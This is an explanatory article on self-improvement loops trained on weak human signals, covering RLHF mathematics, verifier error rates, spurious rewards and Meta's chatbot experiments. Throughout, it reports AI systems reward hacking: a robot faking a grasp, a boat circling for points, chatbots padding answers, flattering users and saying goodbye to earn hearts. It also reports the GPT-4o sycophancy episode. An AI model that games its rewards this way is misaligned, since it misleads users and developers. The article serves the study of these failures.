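# Training AI systems with weak human signals: self-improvement loops and how they drift from intended goals

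## Weak human signals and self-improvement loops: the basic ideas

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. People write example answers, choose between two outputs, press a thumbs-up button, or keep using what the system gave them. This feedback covers a small part of what a system does, and some of it is wrong. A weak human signal is feedback that is sparse, noisy, biased or partial, or comes from someone less capable at the task than the system in training. A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which a system produces work, people or programs score it, and the scores determine how the system changes. If the scores are based on a weak signal, its errors can affect many rounds of change, and the system can drift from what its developers wanted.

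A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs for a developer. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a function that files invoices under the wrong month. The agent changes twelve lines, the developer accepts them, and a day later the lines are still there. The company that runs the agent logs "edit kept" and trains the next version on millions of such records. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this kind of training at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

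The intended goal, meaning what the people running the training want, is correct code that the developer can maintain. The human signal is whether the developer leaves the edit in place. The proxy reward is the number that training raises in place of the goal, such as +1 for a kept edit, −1 for a reverted one and 0 for no edit. The signal can easily diverge from the goal. The developer may keep a wrong edit because she never tried an invoice from December, or revert a correct one because her client changed his mind. Converting the signal into numbers adds another problem. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so on hard requests the agent scores better by doing nothing, although no developer expressed that preference.

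### The 2017 experiments

Much of the current practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions without access to the game score or the task's built-in reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary training on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents matched or beat ordinary training on some of the seven games, but on Qbert the agent failed to learn to clear the first level. A simulated robot also learned to do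 a backflip, for which the environment supplied no reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early failure of the method. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had trouble judging depth from the video, so the researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

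### Five kinds of weakness

A signal is sparse when most behaviour is never judged. In the hour a person spent making the backflip comparisons, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, and nearly all of its rewards came from the network's predictions of what the person would have preferred.

Noise means errors with no consistent direction, such as when a rater misreads a clip or clicks the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of error-free synthetic labels. Often they did only about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40 per cent smaller. Some apparent noise is real disagreement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point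 out that annotators differ in values as well as in attention and expertise, and that a single pooled reward can fit the intended population badly.

Bias is systematic error in one direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, lists several biases in preference data, including preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the reader's stated beliefs (sycophancy). Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but does little to reduce bias. If nine raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if all nine favour the longer answer even when it is worse, their majority vote will be wrong in those cases too.

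With a partial signal, the rater sees only some of what matters, as in the robot hand example. Torque, the turning force at a robot's joints, is another example. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, but a person watching a video cannot see them, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty.

Finally, the rater may be less expert than the system. A developer who knows no cryptography can read every line of an encryption routine, carefully and without bias, and still approve one that leaks the key. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2017, writing that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

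### Turning judgements into training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect examples of good outputs, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical parameters) so that it assigns higher probability to each successive word or word fragment in those examples. The method requires people who can produce good outputs, which is expensive, and for many tasks people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write one.

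Reinforcement learning trains a system on its own attempts. The model or agent in training, called the policy when viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, produces an answer and receives a reward. The update makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. This takes far more scores than people can supply, so developers use a limited set of human judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate any output.

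Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the model assigns to two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

When answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Training minimises −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. With a lead of 1 for A, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. In the second case, the update narrows or reverses the lead. If a rater mistakenly chooses an answer whose reward is lower by 5, the loss is about 5.0 under the plain formula, enough to distort the fit. Allowing for 10 per cent random answers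 reduces that loss to about 2.9.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns a ranking, with no built-in point at which an answer becomes acceptable. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer may be wrong, since a rater who sees two wrong answers still picks the less bad one.

Because the reward model is only an approximation, a policy that maximises its score without restraint tends to find outputs on which the approximation fails. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

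average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the reference model is usually the version that existed before reinforcement learning began, and KL is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of ln(probability under the policy / probability under the reference). The developers choose β. For an illustration, let the reference model give answers A and B half the time each, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. At β = 1, leaving the policy alone is worth 0.5. Always answering A is worth 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, which is worse. The best policy answers A 73 per cent of the time and is worth 0.62. At β = 0.1 the best policy answers A more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, so a useful change costs as much as a harmful change of the same size. A KL penalty can slow the exploitation of a bad reward, but it cannot repair the reward.

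Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues give the derivation. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β × ln(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so training can fit the policy's probabilities directly to people's choices. If β = 1 and the policy has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B relative to the reference, the implied probability that a person prefers A to B is 80 per cent. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it still assumes that one number captures how good an answer is, and flawed comparisons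 still distort training.

### The loop in five steps

Any of these methods can run once. In a self-improvement loop they run repeatedly, and each cycle has five steps.

1. Produce. The current version of the system does some work: it answers prompts, plays a game, edits code.
2. Collect feedback. People judge a portion of the work, or the developers record what users did with it.
3. Score. The feedback becomes a number for each output, often by way of a reward model. In some domains a verifier, meaning any automatic check that accepts or scores an output, takes over much of this step. For its model Composer 2.5, Cursor built tasks in which the agent must rewrite a feature that has been missing from a codebase since an earlier deletion, with the codebase's tests as the reward.
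4. Update. Training, or some other procedure, changes the system so that it scores higher.
5. Gate. The new version must pass a check before it replaces the old one.

Feedback has to be collected repeatedly because the system changes as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. A Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies could go on forever. The early clips came from an unskilled player, so the reward model had to extrapolate when later play differed from anything in them.

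If developers use the gate to choose among many candidate versions by their result on one test, that test gradually becomes another proxy reward. They therefore need a held-out evaluation, a test that the loop neither trains on nor uses to select versions.

The fourth step can leave the weights fixed and instead change an agent's scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. Lambert calls this software the "harness". For instance, a loop might add an instruction to run the tests before every edit. People can read such a change line by line and undo it, which they cannot do with an update to billions of weights. But the usual KL penalty applies to training weights, so a loop that rewrites prompts and code depends more heavily on its gate.

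### Reward hacking and other drift

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The reward in this case came from the game's score rather than a weak human rater, and the score was a poor proxy for racing.

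Drift is the broader term for a system's growing departure from the intended goal over the rounds of a loop, with or without reward hacking. Suppose the coding agent's edits improve every month and developers keep them for good reasons, but the agent gradually stops warning people before it deletes files because the warnings never affected its score. The agent has drifted without reward hacking, since it deserved its rewards but lost a behavior its developers wanted. Lambert reports evidence for a mechanism of this sort from experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. The loss of earlier skills rose closely with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on the new task.

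The boundary is not always sharp. Lambert describes chatbots that grow wordy, flattering or rigid "even without measurable reward hacking". But if raters favour length and the policy learns to pad its answers, the padding raises the proxy score without making them more useful. That fits the definition of hacking, even though the software has no bug. A practical test is to have a careful expert read the highest-scoring outputs. If those are bad, the reward needs repair. If they are good but the system has deteriorated elsewhere, rescoring them will not restore the lost behaviour, and developers have to measure and protect it separately.

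## Judging a human signal before training on it

Before training on a human signal, a team should find out how often it appears, how often it is wrong, what its errors correlate with, and which users never give it. The team can count how often the signal appears from its logs, but to measure the errors, it also needs a random sample of outputs that careful experts have judged without seeing the signal.

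Suppose the makers of the coding agent add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The agent produces 100,000 edits in a week, and developers are happy with 80,000 of them. A happy developer clicks 1 per cent of the time and an unhappy one 4 per cent, so the company collects 800 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down votes. Only 1.6 per cent of edits get a vote, and measured approval is 50 per cent when the true rate is 80 per cent. If a redesign then hides the thumbs-down button and halves its use, measured approval rises to 67 per cent although the edits are no better.

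Dividing each count by its click rate would correct the estimate, giving 800/0.01 = 80,000 and 800/0.04 = 20,000. But the company can learn those rates only by asking a random sample of developers, and no weighting recovers the views of people who never click. If beginners vote and senior engineers don't, the reward will reflect what beginners can see.

The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. A signal that is wrong 20 per cent of the time on short and long answers alike is noisy. A signal that is wrong 5 per cent of the time on short answers and 35 per cent on long ones probably has a length bias, even if its overall error rate is the same. The team should make the same comparison by task type and by user group. (The next section covers Meta's analysis of one such signal, heart reactions.)

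### The cost of random error

Each vote scores +1 if it goes to model B and −1 if it goes to model A. If error-free raters would choose B 60 per cent of the time, the average score would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If raters accidentally reverse their votes with probability e, a vote that should count +1 averages (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, and one that should count −1 averages −(1 − 2e). The overall average shrinks to 0.2 × (1 − 2e). At e = 0.3, it is 0.08, and B's share of the vote falls to 54 per cent.

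Errors barely change the standard deviation of individual votes, which stays close to 1 because each vote is still +1 or −1. The average of n votes therefore has a standard error of about 1/√n. If the average vote is 0.2 without errors, the team needs (2/0.2)² = 100 votes to put it two standard errors above zero. With 30 per cent errors the average falls to 0.08, and the team needs (2/0.08)² = 625. An error rate of e multiplies the number of votes needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at 10 per cent error, 2.8 at 20, 6.25 at 30 and 25 at 40. At 50 per cent no number of votes is enough, and above that the worse model gets more votes on average.

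Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of their error rate, e. Two raters who err independently at rate e agree with probability a = (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. If they agree on 58 per cent of pairs, then (1 − 2e)² = 0.16, so e is 30 per cent. The estimate is too low when raters share a bias, because the bias makes them agree more often.

Many signals accept or reject a single output, and the two kinds of error can have different rates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, summarise both in one number:

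J = 1 − (share of wrong outputs accepted) − (share of correct outputs rejected)

J is the average reward for a correct output minus the average for a wrong one. When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

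### Why more votes do not correct a bias

Suppose 20 per cent of votes go to the longer answer regardless of quality, while the other 80 per cent go to the better answer. Two equally good models that write at the same length each win half the time. If one starts to write longer answers that are no better, it wins half of the quality votes and all of the length votes, so its win rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6).

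With 100 votes the standard error is about 5 points, and the team might still doubt the result. With 10,000 votes it is 0.5 points, and the estimate settles firmly on 60 per cent. The bias can even reverse a ranking: a model that wins just 40 per cent of the quality votes, but always writes more, finishes with 52 per cent. (RSI Arena, in the section on agents that train models, has a length effect of its own.)

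One remedy for length bias is to compare only answers of about equal length. The votes that length used to decide then split roughly evenly. This has the same effect as a 10 per cent random error rate, which can be offset by collecting 1.6 times as many labels. The method works only for biases that someone has thought to look for.

### Noisy rewards in training experiments

The arithmetic above treats labels as a fixed sample. In training, the model also changes in response to errors in the labels. Most experiments on this use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program scores each answer 1 or 0. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers receive a 1, the average is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less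 likely.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) modelled this process with random verifier errors. When J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear and noise mainly slows the learning. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is below zero, wrong answers take over. The paper's experiments on code generation matched these predictions, although false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

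Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B (one of Alibaba's open models) rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.85 per cent. But Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A team therefore cannot use the formula to determine a safe error rate.

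Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean checker. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A low error rate at the start offers little protection if the few errors share a feature that the model can reproduce.

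### Gains from random rewards

A model can also improve when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Answers that received a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
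| Majority vote | Those that matched the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those that matched a plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a 50 per cent chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with a boxed expression, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the base model. Llama models and OLMo2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly stayed the same or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than all the models, correct labels clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

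Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already tended to write Python code in its answers, though it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with random rewards, 95.6 per cent of answers contained code. Shao and colleagues got much of the same benefit without any training by forcing each answer to open with a sentence about solving the problem in Python, which raised accuracy by 15.0 points.

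In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthen a habit because of clipping, which limits how far one update can multiply the probability of a word fragment. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a fragment with a probability of 50 per cent can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1 per cent can gain only 0.2, so common behaviour has more room to grow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well.

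Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Both models scored zero on a benchmark released later. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model.

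Memorised test questions cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated arithmetic problems and still found gains in some versions of OLMo-2. They compared a version from the end of general pre-training with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding curated, task-focused data. In 16 paired runs, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written those answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7.

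In a separate test with live sampling, correct rewards raised the earlier version's score by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Random rewards raised the later version's score by 26.8 points on average, but that gain came mainly from four of the eight runs. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

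The mechanism is still in dispute, but it is fairly clear that an improvement after training does not prove the signal carried any information about quality. A team also needs to train with random rewards for comparison, and to do several runs of each kind, because a single run can improve by chance.

### When only the rejections are reliable

Many checks can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. Passing a test, for example, means only that this test found no bug. Human signals often work the same way. A crash report is good evidence against an edit, but a user keeping the edit is only weak evidence in its favour, because it may fail on a case nobody has tried, such as a December invoice.

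In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this asymmetry with two Qwen3 models on three coding benchmarks, a logic benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. Between 95.8 and 100 per cent of rejected answers were wrong, but so were between 19.7 and 77.5 per cent of accepted answers. The figure for rejected answers is necessarily 100 per cent on the coding tests and logic constraints, because a correct answer must pass them.

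Most of the answers a verifier accepts can be wrong even when the verifier is quite accurate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers to hard coding problems are correct, and the tests pass every correct answer and catch 88 per cent of the wrong ones. About 113 of the 940 wrong answers still pass, so 65 per cent of the 173 accepted answers are wrong. These figures are close to those for the smaller model on TACO, one of the coding benchmarks. J is 0.88, which looks excellent, because J is the difference between the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers and doesn't account for how rare right answers are.

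Xu and colleagues therefore train only on the rejections. Their method lowers the probability of each rejected answer and treats accepted answers as unlabelled. This effect weakens once the rejected answer is less likely than under the reference model. The method also scales each update by the share of accepted answers in the group. The weight is 0.25 if 4 of 16 answers are accepted, and zero if none are, because the model has then produced no alternative worth moving towards.

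After rejection-only training, the smaller model solved an average of 52.9 per cent of problems across the five benchmarks in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 48.9 per cent after standard GRPO and 46.9 per cent before training. GRPO did better with a single attempt. On CodeContests, another of the coding benchmarks, the GRPO-trained model solved 37.2 per cent of problems on the first try, while the rejection-only model solved 26.9 per cent, barely above the untrained model's 25.0 per cent. With 512 attempts, the GRPO-trained model solved 48.5 per cent and the rejection-only model 67.0 per cent.

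Producing more correct answers among 512 attempts helps only if the correct ones can be identified, and the check available in this setting can't do that. These results favour GRPO for an agent that gets one try at a developer's request. Rejection-only training looks better suited to a system that generates many candidates and sends those that survive filtering to a stronger check.

### Choosing which outputs to label

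When expert labels are scarce, the team should use them where the existing signal is least reliable. In the example of 1,000 answers, checking the 173 accepted ones finds all 113 false acceptances, while checking 173 chosen at random from the full set would find about 20.

People collecting comparisons often label pairs on which the reward model is unsure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, one label gives p(1 − p) of information about the difference in reward, where p is the predicted chance that a person chooses the first answer. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so a label on the uncertain pair gives about five times as much information. But close pairs are also hard for people to judge. If raters reverse 40 per cent of their votes on such pairs, each label gives only 4 per cent as much information as before, and the advantage disappears. Those pairs need a better rater or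 a clearer question.

Which items are labelled can decide whether training works. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer, a method prone to collapse because the model can grow more confident in its mistakes. Obtaining true labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

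Selection also helps repair the checks themselves. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on programming tasks whose unit tests accept some wrong code. The share of wrongly accepted code did not grow during training in any of three model families, and the average results looked harmless. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that an audit could identify in advance. According to Gupta and Joshi, auditing 16 sample programs per task was enough to locate the problem, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of it.

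A team that directs its expert labels at suspicious outputs should still reserve some for a random sample. Otherwise, it will overestimate the overall error rate and miss faults that nobody suspected.

### A test procedure for a candidate signal

1. Count the share of outputs that receive the signal, by task type and user group. Ask a random sample of the users who stayed silent what they thought of their outputs.
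2. Have experts judge 300 random outputs that carry the signal. If they find errors in 20 per cent, the 95 per cent margin is about ±4.5 points. Record false acceptances and false rejections separately, and calculate J. For comparisons, estimate e and the number of extra labels it implies.
3. Look for features that predict the errors, such as length, format or agreement with the user's opinion. Then change one feature and hold the content fixed, for instance by padding an answer with repetition, and see whether the votes move. If the judge is a language model, also submit empty answers and a lone colon, which Gupta and Joshi report some judges will approve.
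4. Run a small training trial with the signal, with random rewards and with expert labels. Use several runs of each, at least two unrelated base models, and test questions that the models cannot have seen. If the signal does no better than random rewards, do not scale it up.
5. Have experts judge fresh outputs from the trained model and measure the errors again. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test may not match its performance in use. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. If false acceptances have risen, or now share a form that the model can easily repeat, repair the signal before training further.

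## Training on what users do and say

Companies that run chatbots and coding agents can collect feedback from people as they use the product. A user might tap a heart under an answer, revert an edit, or retype the same request in an irritated tone. These signals cost almost nothing and come from the people the system is supposed to serve, whereas most comparison data comes from paid annotators. Most published evidence on training with these signals comes from the companies themselves, because they have the users, and outsiders cannot repeat the live experiments.

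### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on a message and picking the emoji. About 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages get a heart, which is still a great many at Meta's scale.

The team wanted a signal that reflected long-term satisfaction, so they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on that first day. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving). If 30 per cent of users normally stay, 8 per cent higher odds means 31.6 per cent stay. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with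 7 per cent lower odds.

This is weak support for using hearts as a training target. Users gave an average of one heart per thousand messages, so the regression mainly compares the few people who gave any hearts with the many who gave none. Cheerful people may both give more hearts and stay longer, so the regression cannot show that changing the answers to get more hearts would make anyone stay.

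The team then trained a reward model, called P[Love], to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent. (In the raw logs, a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.)

Unlike the pairwise comparisons described earlier, a heart is a response to one answer, with no second answer to compare. It may also reflect the user's mood or an earlier turn. To estimate how much the missing second answer matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, removed one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on full pairs. But the labels still came from annotators who had compared two answers, so the experiment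 did not test the effect of mood or context.

P[Love] ranked a message with a heart above one without 85 per cent of the time. Its scores had little relation to length, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the team expected it to help only with tone and style. They also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare the results. However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of what happens once a model is trained to maximise P[Love].

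To train the model, Han and colleagues combined P[Love] with two reward models built on annotators' labels, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights for P[Love]. The model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, subject to a KL penalty.

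| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95 per cent interval for the moderate version's gain is from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

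Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero. The differences between scores are easier to interpret. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below, which implies about 52 per cent.

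Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so P[Love] tends to score refusals low. The team tried to remove such examples from its training data with a safety classifier. This barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. After training, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear, and it overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user greeted a trained version, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

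But the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent adds only about 2 per cent to the heart rate. Most of the 28 per cent gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the team noticed when reading the answers. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

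Whether the cheerful tone is also reward hacking depends on what Meta wanted. Much of the gain was real if the goal was a warmer companion, but if it was a more useful assistant, training for hearts worked against that goal. The live results can't settle the question because they cover hearts but not retention, which was the reason for choosing hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a misplaced goodbye would earn nothing, but they had not yet tried this.

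### Why another Meta team stopped training on user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was engagement, which it measured in week-long A/B tests by breadth (the average share of periods in which a user engages) and depth (the amount of engagement among people who engage at all). The main reward came from annotators who compared pairs of replies. The team also trained models to predict five user actions: continuing the chat within ten minutes, leaving a heart, leaving a thumbs-up, leaving a thumbs-down, and writing a comment.

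They found four biases in these signals. Users rarely click thumbs-up on a clarifying question because they wait for the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs undervalues questions and favours wordy answers. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common, and this rewards flattery. The balance of positive and negative reactions varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the reply's quality. Finally, the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

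Some of these biases are easier for a policy to exploit than others. GRPO scores each answer against others to the same prompt, so a bonus that depends only on the earlier conversation cancels out. The bias still makes the reward model worse at judging replies. A bonus for saying goodbye, or for answering instead of asking, depends on the reply, so training can increase it directly. A policy can partly exploit a bonus for romance, because a reply can steer the conversation toward romance.

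Version 12 was the team's main failure. The reward model built on user traffic scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. But a reward model built on conversations with internal testers scored them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the live test, breadth rose by just 0.05 per cent and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent.

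The team now treats a very high score as a warning. It keeps the reward model's preference for a new version below 65 per cent, aims for about 60, and investigates when the two reward models disagree sharply. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15, which followed these rules.

They also do not use the user-signal models as rewards in reinforcement learning. Two of the five, which predict thumbs-up and continued chat, now help rank sampled replies. The system generates several replies to a prompt from recent traffic, and the top-ranked one becomes a fine-tuning example if its score is high enough. Nie and colleagues cite the failure of version 12 as one reason for this change, but report no experiment that isolates how much the user signals contributed to that failure.

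Ranking is safer in a single round because it can only select from replies that existing models already write, but this protection weakens over many rounds. Suppose 2 per cent of replies contain an unnecessary goodbye, and the ranking always puts those replies first. If the best of four replies is selected each time, about 8 per cent of the selected replies (1 − 0.98⁴) will contain a goodbye. If the next version copies the selected replies exactly and the process repeats, the share rises to 28 per cent. The goodbyes in the heart experiment arose from this kind of repeated best-of-four selection. Ranking therefore needs the same monitoring as reinforcement learning, though problems should develop more slowly.

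Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), working outside Meta, found a similar difference between using behavioural signals to choose replies and training on them. Their paper, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studies a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Their model predicts 39 signals of user behaviour, such as gaining an insight, complaining, or coming back within a few days. In simulated conversations, rewarding long user messages led to more distress and rumination, while rewarding agreement made users write less. A weighted combination of 26 signals avoided these problems when the team used it only to choose among candidate replies. When they used the same combination as the reward for GRPO training, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little useful content added.

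Slingshot instead fine-tuned its model on pairs of the model's own high-scoring and low-scoring replies. The company reports that this version improved retention in a live test, but it does not name the base model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

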